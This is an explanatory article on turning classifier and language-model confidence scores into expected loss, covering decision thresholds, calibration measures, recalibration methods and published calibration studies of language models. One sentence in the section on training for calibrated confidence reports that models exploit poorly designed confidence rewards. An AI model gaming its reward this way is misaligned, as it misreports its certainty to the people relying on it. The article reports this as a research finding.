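# Turning model confidence into expected loss for deployment decisions

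## From a confidence score to an expected loss

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model attaches to an output, meant to show how likely the output is to be right or an event is to occur. A fraud model might give a card payment a score of 0.12, for a 12% chance of fraud. An expected loss is the average of the possible losses from a decision, each weighted by its probability. Statisticians call this "risk". Someone deciding whether and how to deploy a model needs the expected loss, but the model supplies only the score. The calculation that converts one to the other is short, but it relies on assumptions about the scores, the losses and the cases, and most of the practical difficulty is in those assumptions.

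Content filters are a convenient example because the decision has only two options. Companies that run chatbots commonly use a classifier to screen the model's inputs, its outputs, or both. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, in which the filter gives each text a harm score and blocks the exchange when the score exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much loss the mistakes cause.

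### Two errors and a loss table

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 requests a month. Of these, 10,000 (1%) are harmful and 990,000 are legitimate. The 1% is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event of interest is present. A false positive is acting when the event is absent, here by blocking a legitimate request. A false negative is failing to act when the event is present, here by passing a harmful one.

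To measure how often each error happens, developers run the filter on a test set of cases that were kept out of training and whose right answers are known. The test gives the share of harmful cases that the filter misses and the share of legitimate cases that it blocks. It usually does not give the base rate, which an operator has to get from its own traffic. Hu and colleagues tested on 1,250 conversations whose prompts annotators had written by hand, with harmful ones deliberately over-represented, and they warn against reading the results as production rates. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies scores that drive allow-or-block and keep-or-discard decisions, using six test sets in which between 44% and 67% of the cases were positive.

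The two errors seldom cost the same. Messoudi and Mansar treat letting an unsafe input through as a critical failure and blocking a benign one as a lesser loss of usefulness. A loss table puts numbers on the difference. For the invented filter, blocking a legitimate request costs 1 and passing a harmful one costs 19:

| | Request is harmful | Request is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 0 | 1 |
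| Filter passes | 19 | 0 |

The unit can be dollars or anything else the decision-maker can add up. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness, and that multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged. Only the ratio of the costs therefore matters for the decision, and here a missed harmful request is 19 times as bad as a wrongly blocked legitimate one.

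The 19 is an average over harmful requests that get past the input filter, and some of those cause no harm because the model handles them safely. Hu and colleagues think this helps explain why, in their comparison, filtering only the model's responses gave more useful outcomes than filtering users' inputs. An operator should include those requests in the average, with a loss at or near zero, before settling on a figure.

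Correct decisions can have costs even though their cells contain zeros. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) starts from four costs, one per cell, and subtracts the part that no model can change. Each error is then assigned only the extra cost compared with handling the same case correctly. These values are safe for comparing two systems on the same cases, but their totals can mislead because they omit the costs that were subtracted.

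Elkan's example is a cost table that came with a German credit dataset. Refusing a good borrower costs 1 (the forgone profit), lending to a bad one costs 5 (the lost principal), and correct decisions cost 0. Suppose a bank lends to one good and one bad borrower and refuses one of each. It gains 1, loses 5 and makes nothing on the two it refused, so it ends up 4 down. A bank that lends to four good borrowers who repay ends up 4 up. The two results differ by 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The table still leads to the right decision for each customer because the difference between lending and refusing is correct, but its totals don't measure how much money the bank gains or loses.

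### The decision threshold

Suppose that a request has probability p of being harmful, and write c_FP for the loss from a false positive and c_FN for the loss from a false negative. Blocking the request does damage only if it is legitimate, so the expected loss of blocking is (1 − p) × c_FP. Passing it does damage only if it is harmful, so the expected loss of passing is p × c_FN. As p rises, the first quantity falls and the second grows. They are equal at the value p* for which

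(1 − p*) × c_FP = p* × c_FN

Moving the terms in p* to one side gives c_FP = p* × (c_FP + c_FN), and so

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The decision threshold is the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. If blocking a harmless request has a loss of 1 and passing a harmful one has a loss of 19, the filter's threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A request with a 3% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 0.57 if the filter passes it and 0.97 if the filter blocks it, so the filter should pass it. At 10%, the expected losses are 1.90 for passing and 0.90 for blocking, so the filter should block it. At 5%, both expected losses are 0.95.

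So the filter should block a request that is 90% likely to be legitimate. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably genuine. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a genuine one costs it $20 in customer annoyance, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of the amount. On a $50 purchase, wrongly refusing therefore costs $21 and wrongly approving costs $70, so the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above 23%. On a $1,000 purchase, the costs are $40 and $1,020, and the threshold drops to 3.8%. The bank should therefore approve a $50 payment with a 10% chance of fraud but refuse a $1,000 payment with the same chance.

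Much the same formula applies to any decision with two options. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) consider a university deciding whether to offer a student academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile when the probability of dropout is at least about 9.1%. Without both costs, the threshold can't be calculated, however good the probability. The costs can also be unequal in the other direction, which raises the threshold above one-half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether to keep a donated kidney in the standard sequence of offers or route it outside. In its reported results, wrongly keeping the kidney in sequence costs 1 and wrongly routing it out costs 0.5, so keeping it in sequence requires a probability of at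 least two-thirds that this is the right choice.

The base rate does not appear in the formula because p already accounts for it. The rarer harmful requests are, the less likely any given suspicious request is to be harmful. The formula also keeps probability separate from cost, so if the scores are calibrated (cases scored 80% turn out true 80% of the time), the operator can move the threshold when costs change without changing the model. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls this property "immensely useful".

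### What accuracy leaves out

Over a whole month, the operator can work out the expected loss per request from the error rates:

expected loss = base rate × share of harmful requests missed × c_FN + (1 − base rate) × share of legitimate requests blocked × c_FP

Suppose the filter catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of legitimate ones. The first term is 0.01 × 0.10 × 19 = 0.019 and the second is 0.99 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0198, for a total of 0.0388. The table compares this with two policies that need no model.

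| Policy | Harmful requests passed | Legitimate requests blocked | Accuracy | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 10,000 | 0 | 99% | 0.19 |
| Use the filter | 1,000 | 19,800 | 97.92% | 0.0388 |
| Block everything | 0 | 990,000 | 1% | 0.99 |

The filter makes more than twice as many mistakes as passing everything, but its total loss is about a fifth as large. More than two-thirds of the requests it blocks are legitimate, which would look like failure to anyone who didn't know how the two kinds of mistake are weighted. The result doesn't depend on the ratio being exactly 19. The filter prevents 9,000 harmful passes and wrongly blocks 19,800 requests, so it beats passing everything whenever the loss from a harmful pass is more than 2.2 times the loss from a wrongful block.

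Accuracy gives the opposite ranking because it weights every mistake equally. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* that ranking models by accuracy assumes a miss and a false alarm cause the same loss, which puts the threshold at 50%. They call this assumption pathological because in many decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, a miss causes a far greater loss than a false alarm.

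Meteorologists faced this problem in the nineteenth century. In July 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published a set of experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that two months later the critic G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms. Neither percentage accounts for the relative losses from missed tornadoes and false alarms. Finley's forecasts were better than never predicting a tornado if the loss from a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times the loss from a false alarm, and few people living in a tornado's path would put the ratio that low. That November the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a formula for the average profit per prediction, which was quite possibly,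 in Murphy's view, the first analytical treatment of a weather forecast's value.

The better threshold for a filter also depends on the base rate of harmful requests and the losses assigned to each kind of error, which the model does not supply. *CT0* (2026) reports a fast screening model's results on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 benign ones, all adversarial. With the threshold at a score of 0.3, the model caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the benign ones. At 0.2 it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. The lower threshold is more accurate on that test set, at about 94% against 89%, because nine in ten of the requests are harmful. But with the invented filter's base rate and losses, the higher threshold is better, with an expected loss of about 0.087 per request against 0.169. At that base rate, the lower threshold would be better only if a harmful pass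 were more than about 140 times as bad as a wrongful block. These figures are not forecasts for any real service, since ordinary users would probably trigger fewer false alarms than requests from an adversarial benchmark.

Operators revisit this balance after launch. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic revised the biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5, which hands flagged queries to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change cut these handovers by about 85% in testing, and ordinary health and study questions were among those that benefited most. This reduces false positives, but the effect on total expected loss also depends on how many harmful queries the revised filter lets through and the loss each one causes.

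### From a test result to a loss in use

The example filter's error rates are exact because they are invented, but real error rates are estimated from samples. If a filter misses 100 of 1,000 harmful test cases, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the true rate may be higher. The 95% upper confidence bound is the highest true rate at which a test of 1,000 cases would still produce 100 or fewer misses at least 5% of the time, which is about 11.7%. With 10 misses in 100 cases, the observed rate is again 10%, but the bound rises to about 16.4% because chance has a larger effect on a small test. The 95% describes the procedure rather than this one filter. Over many repeated samples, the procedure places the bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time. A cautious operator can use the bound in the loss formula instead of the observed rate. Using the 11.7% bound raises the expected loss from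 0.0388 to about 0.042. The bound stays above zero even when a test finds no errors. By the calculation that Messoudi and Mansar use, showing with 90% confidence that an error rate is below 5% takes at least 45 test cases, even if the system gets every one right.

Sampling error is the easiest uncertainty to handle, because a larger test shrinks it. But even a large test gives the expected loss in use only if four conditions hold. The scores have to be calibrated, or a threshold of 5% will not fall where the two expected losses are equal. The decision-maker has to know how large the possible losses are, or at least their ratio. Cases in use have to resemble the test cases in both base rate and content. Finally, the failures that matter have to be common enough to appear in the test. A failure that occurs once in ten million requests will almost certainly be absent from a test of ten thousand,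 even if it would cause a large loss.

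## Checking and correcting a model's confidence

The invented filter's 5% threshold is correct only if about one in twenty of the requests that score 5% are harmful. Anyone with labelled test cases can check this, using a score for each case and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply both. Yet they found no calibration figures in the published reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An operator therefore has to measure calibration or rely on outside studies.

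### Where scores come from

A content filter computes a raw number for each class, here "harmful" and "legitimate", and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A language model does the same each time it picks the next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. This product is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because it is the probability of one exact wording and a correct answer can have many. For example, twenty tokens at 95% each multiply to 36%. Researchers often adjust for length, in this case by taking the twentieth root, which brings the figure back to 95%. Step-by-step reasoning also distorts token probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues noticed in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that once a model has written "the answer is C"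 in its working, the token C becomes much more likely.

Token probabilities are also getting harder to obtain. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini models stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. The usual substitute is stated confidence, where the prompt asks the model to give a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure" with its answer. This works with any model, but the numbers are coarse. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%. Older studies tended to favour token probabilities for reasons like this. But Hsiao found that when recent GPT models judged the quality of texts, stated confidence performed better than token probabilities on the more subjective tasks, at least with a carefully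 designed prompt.

Another option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten match, the score is 70%. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten runs instead of one. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets a high score.

People with access to a model's internals can train a separate predictor. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) of six language models as they wrote their answers, and trained classifiers to predict from these whether each answer was right. The classifier's probability becomes the confidence score. This method needs labelled examples from the task, and an operator that rents a closed model can't use it.

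### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and attaches one of three scores to each answer.

| Score | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions that are correct against the model's confidence score. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, as at 90% here, and points above it show underconfidence, as at 20%. Real scores take many values, so evaluators first group similar scores into bins, then plot each bin's share of correct predictions against its average score.

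The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

For the table, ECE is 2 + 0 + 5 = 7 points, or 0.07. The result depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins. If all 1,000 answers go into one bin, the average score is 67%, the share right is 64%, and ECE drops to 3 points because the underconfidence at the bottom cancels part of the overconfidence at the top. Very narrow bins inflate ECE because each holds few answers. Even when a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, the share right will differ from it by chance, by about 11 points on average in a bin of 10 answers and about 1 point in a bin of 1,000.

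Studies bin confidence scores differently, so an ECE of 0.05 in one study may not be comparable to 0.05 in another. Michael and colleagues used ten equal-width bins plus one for answers with exactly 100% confidence, while Hsiao put equal numbers of cases in each bin. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it helps to report the average confidence score minus the share of correct answers, which is +3 points here.

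### Calibrated but useless

The model in the table would have an ECE of zero if it gave every answer a score of 64%, its overall accuracy. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use them to decide which answers to trust. Subramani and colleagues show how misleading ECE can be with a task where a model is right half the time. A constant score of 50% has an ECE of zero, while a predictor that gives every right answer 75% and every wrong one 25% has an ECE of 0.25, although it separates the two perfectly.

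The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Lower is better, and the expected value is lowest when each score equals the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with that property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score can also serve as an average of losses over all possible cost ratios. When every answer in a bin has the same score, it splits exactly into three parts:

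Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall share of answers that are right. The calibration term is the average squared gap between the confidence score and the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each bin's share of right answers and a, and it grows as the scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. For the table, the calibration term is 0.007, discrimination is 0.0364 and a(1 − a) is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304, so the Brier score is 0.007 − 0.0364 + 0.2304 = 0.201. A model that always reports 64% confidence has no calibration error and no discrimination, so its Brier score is 0.2304. The Brier score therefore ranks the informative model ahead of the constant one, even though ECE ranks it behind.

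Evaluators often measure discrimination separately with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Counting ties as half, AUROC is about 71% for the table and 50% for any model that gives every answer the same score. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a model can have an excellent AUROC even if its percentages are all far too high.

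Subramani and colleagues' results show why both properties matter. On tool-calling tasks, a statistical baseline that didn't use activations had a lower calibration error (0.02) than their predictors (0.05 to 0.07 for those trained on raw activations). But the best of the raw-activation predictors scored 0.87, and the baseline 0.78, on their 0-to-1 measure of how useful the scores are for deciding what to trust. On summaries of scientific papers, the two were almost level.

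### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration replaces each score with a corrected one. It uses a calibration set, meaning labelled cases that developers kept out of training.

Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers behind the probabilities by a constant T, the temperature, and converts the results back into probabilities. The developer tries different values of T on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest log loss, a proper scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With two outcomes, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 95% (19 to 1) becomes 81% (about 4.4 to 1). For the table above, the best T is about 1.57, which changes 20%, 60% and 90% to roughly 29%, 56% and 80% and cuts ECE from 7 points to 1.3.

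The method fits only one number, so it can work with a fairly small calibration set, but it is also rigid. In the example it makes the 60% score slightly worse, and with two outcomes it cannot change a score of 50%, even if only 40% of those cases turn out true. The method also needs the raw numbers, which a developer can calculate from a stated percentage, but not from a stated 100%, because the odds are infinite.

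Platt scaling adds a shift. The developer takes the raw number s (for a percentage, the logarithm of its odds) and fits two constants, a and b, so that the corrected score is

1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The constant a stretches or squeezes the scores, much as temperature does, and b moves all of them up or down. Adjusting b corrects a filter whose scores are all too high, including those at 50%. The method still assumes that the true relationship follows this S-shaped curve. If a model is well calibrated at both ends and overconfident in the middle, no choice of a and b will fix it.

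Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. The developer sorts the calibration cases by score and writes 1 for each harmful request and 0 for each legitimate one. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the developer replaces both with their average. If an averaged group is still higher than the value after it, the developer merges them and averages over the whole group, continuing until the values never fall. Six cases with the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. The resulting step function can follow almost any shape, but fitting it takes far more data than fitting two constants. In this six-case example, the lowest step is a probability of exactly zero, so a filter that used it would pass every request on that step, however large the loss from a miss.

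The developer fits all three methods to the calibration set, so they have to measure the improvement on other cases. The calibration set also needs the same base rate as real use. If half of its requests are harmful but only 1% of real requests are, the corrected scores will be much too high. No recalibration method can separate two answers that have the same score. Perfectly correcting the table lowers the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.194, and lowering it further requires better information about which answers are right.

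### How well calibrated language models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a percentage with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having seen the thing in question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. Picking an option at random and giving it 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

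These Brier scores reflect both calibration and accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so giving every answer 82.7% confidence would have scored 0.143. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time. Giving every answer 70.5% confidence would have scored 0.208, but the volunteer scored 0.105. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative than Gemini's about which answers were right, even though their Brier scores are nearly equal.

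A model's calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues ran a preregistered test of 11 models, from Claude Haiku 3 (2024) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their average score was 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers had the models guess a person's age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, they averaged 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the margin, but by less than the true probability did. A model can therefore look calibrated on a benchmark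 of mixed difficulty and still be overconfident in a deployment that sends it mostly hard cases.

The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, shows the same pattern. In September 2026, entries with accuracy above 30% had calibration errors of 20% to 57%, and entries below 10% had errors of 69% to 89%. Scale Labs squares the gaps before averaging, so these figures aren't comparable with ECE. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that did best in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. The errors are high partly because contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, and a model will tend to look overconfident on questions picked because similar models got them wrong.

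Questions about the future avoid that selection, and models can't have memorised the answers. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. The paper reports an ECE of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, but the comparison is unreliable. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", and GPT-5.2 evidently gave its confidence in its own answer instead. Its number was above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, although only 40% of the outcomes were "yes" and its yes-or-no answers were 65.3% accurate. It is safer to compare each model's average confidence in its chosen answer with its accuracy. GPT-5.2 had an average confidence of 80.1% and an accuracy of 65.3%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 73.8% and 69.3%. The other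 three models were also overconfident, by 9 to 16 points. Anyone who uses stated confidence should check what event the number refers to before computing anything from it.

Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but these data can't establish that. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have better evidence in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, because they varied how much the same model reasoned. They tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025, which often gave confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. More reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. Having a model look for flaws in its earlier reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

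Other results suggest that reasoning can improve calibration. On the age-at-death questions, Michael and colleagues' five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six other models, with almost the same accuracy. For GPT-5, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, although some of that improvement may come from higher accuracy. Reasoning models may well be better calibrated overall, while a longer chain of reasoning on a hard question still raises confidence more than it should.

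Models also overrate their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a broad multiple-choice test, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised average ECE from about 6 points to 19, and the chat format added almost 3 more. The researchers then showed the tuned models identical answers, attributed either to the model or to the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was attributed to the model, depending on how the prompt asked for confidence. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore an easy correction. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

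Prompts also helped in Hsiao's study of models as judges, which tested models up to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt that warned about past overconfidence and included an instruction to argue both sides first cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error on fact-checking tasks from 8.9% to 3.8%. Older models lost accuracy with the same prompt.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) covers the newest models with published figures. It tested agents on 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, Claude Fable 5 averaged about 92% confidence and was right 89% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. Adding irrelevant documents lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy to about 78% and its average confidence to about 88%, excluding four answers without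 a usable percentage. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell to 79%, but its confidence stayed near 98%. The sample is small. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller. Without the irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer at least 90% confidence, so recalibration can do little more than replace 98% with something like 83%. None of these studies covers later models.

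### Training models to give calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives no reason to report doubt. A method called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, has the model state a confidence c and subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = outcome − (c − outcome)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². The model maximises it by stating confidence c = p and can increase it further by raising p, so the reward favours both honesty and accuracy. A penalty based on log loss would not always favour accuracy. At p = 0.5, an honest answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*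 (2026) shows that models exploit poorly designed rewards of this general kind on practical datasets. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier approach to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as at the end.

Even with a sound reward, reinforcement learning may not correct a model's confidence if the model rarely expresses doubt. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied the confidence prior, the range of confidence values a model produces before this training. In three small open models, fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones. Training can only reward or punish values that the model produces, and the researchers prove that the push on each value is proportional to how often it appears. When they trained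 the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model moved its usual percentages closer to its average accuracy without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value so the model practises the whole range. The model learns what confidence to state from all the chosen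 answers, but learns reasoning only from the right ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination and left accuracy about the same.

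## What calibration error costs in a decision

Recalibration narrows the gap between scores and frequencies but rarely closes it, so an operator needs to know how much loss the remaining error causes. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure this, because it counts a 20-point gap the same wherever it occurs. In a decision, an 8-point gap can cause a large loss even when a 20-point gap elsewhere causes none.

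### Regret at one threshold

Regret is the extra expected loss from acting on a score instead of the true probability. For the invented filter, a wrongful block has a loss of 1 and a harmful pass has a loss of 19, so it blocks requests that score above 5%. Suppose requests scoring 2% are actually harmful 10% of the time. The filter passes them, at an expected loss of 1.9 each. Blocking them would give an expected loss of 0.9, so the regret is 1.0 per request. Now suppose requests scoring 40% are harmful 60% of the time. The filter blocks them and would still block them if it used the true probability, so the regret is zero.

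Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the general formula. If the score and the true probability fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold,

regret = (c_FP + c_FN) × |true probability − threshold|

and otherwise the regret is zero. For the first group of requests this gives 20 × |0.10 − 0.05| = 1.0. The score matters only for which side of the threshold it is on, so a score of 4.9% would have cost just as much as 2%. Small crossings are cheap. A score of 4% where the truth is 6% costs 0.2. The two directions are also very unequal, because regret can reach 19 for a request the filter wrongly passes but never exceeds 1 for one it wrongly blocks.

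The same miscalibrated scores can therefore harm one user's decisions without affecting another's. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) describe a forecaster that gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. Its ECE is 0.20. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would never change what they do. But someone with a threshold of 30% takes an umbrella every day, even though the true chance of rain is below their threshold on half of all days.

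One proposed fix is to weight ECE by the direction of the error. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* works through an invented cancer model with five risk groups and an ECE of 0.0675. Counting underestimates five times as heavily raises the figure to 0.1275, mostly because one group has an average score of 45% and a true rate of 60%. That weighting makes sense if harm grows with the size of the error, for instance because patients act on the number itself. But the weighted ECE doesn't measure regret. If a missed cancer also caused five times the loss of a false alarm, the decision threshold would be about 17%, and the regret would be zero because each group's average score and true rate are on the same side of that threshold.

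### The worst case over all decisions

A developer that supplies scores to many customers may not know any of their thresholds. Hu and Wu's answer has two steps, which Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, set out in a survey of the field. The calibration fixed decision loss covers one task. It is the expected payoff a decision-maker could get by recalibrating the scores first, minus the payoff from trusting them as they are. With two options, this is the average regret from miscalibration. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such loss over all tasks whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, however many options they have. It is zero only if the scores are perfectly calibrated. In general,

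ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

An ECE of 0.10 is thus compatible with a CDL anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20. Miscalibration does the most damage when the same decision threshold falls between the score and the true probability in many cases. Gopalan and Hu give examples close to both ends of the range. In the high-loss example, every case scores 50% and the true probability is 60%. Someone who earns 1 for a correct guess, and guesses "yes" only when the score is above 50%, is right 40% of the time instead of 60%, a loss of 0.20. In the low-loss example, the scores are spread evenly from 10% to 100% and each is 10 points too high. Any one threshold then falls between the score and the true probability in at most about 11% of cases, and the CDL is only about 0.011.

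The limit on payoffs matters when one outcome causes a very large loss. The filter's losses run from 0 to 19, so its operator must multiply the CDL by 19. A CDL of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that miscalibration adds no more than 0.19 to the expected loss per request, which is as much as the operator would lose by passing every request. For this bound to be smaller than the filter's entire expected loss of 0.0388, the CDL has to be below about 0.002.

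CDL is also hard to estimate, and it can jump after a trivial change in the scores. Gopalan and Hu show the jump for ECE with two equally common kinds of case, one where the event always happens and one where it never does. A model that scores both at 50% is perfectly calibrated. If it instead scores them at 50.1% and 49.9% respectively, ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, and CDL rises to at least 0.249. Yet nobody makes worse decisions with the new scores. Anyone whose threshold lies between the two scores now decides perfectly, and everyone else acts as before. CDL rises because it measures the shortfall from the payoff available after recalibration, and the new scores increase that payoff.

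A lower CDL therefore doesn't identify the better of two models. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) makes the same point about existing calibration measures in general, which don't directly show which of two miscalibrated models would serve users better. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that no finite sample is enough to audit the full CDL. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces the first measure that evaluators can estimate from a small sample and that still bounds the harm to any decision-maker.

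### Forecasting what a rule will cost

Before launch, an operator can predict a decision rule's average loss on its own unlabelled cases by treating the model's scores as true probabilities. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, call the difference between this prediction and the actual average loss the reliability gap. They study forecasts of a quantity, such as the length of a patient's hospital stay, that give probabilities for the full range of possible values. The usual standard for such forecasts is average calibration, which requires that, across all patients, the true stay is shorter than the forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, shorter than its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on.

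Forecasts that are calibrated on average can still give the wrong expected loss for a decision rule. Suppose a hospital can promise an occupied bed to a new patient if the current one is likely to leave within three days. A promise it can't keep is a loss of 3 and a bed left empty is a loss of 1, so the threshold is 75%. For half the patients, the forecast chance of leaving in time is 90% and the true chance is 80%. For the other half, the forecast is 50% and the true chance is 60%. The forecast and true chances both average 70%. The hospital promises the first group's beds and not the second's, which is the right decision for both groups, so its regret is zero. But it expects an average loss of 0.5 × 0.10 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.40 and incurs 0.5 × 0.20 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.60. The forecast errors cancel across all patients but not within the two groups the rule treats differently.

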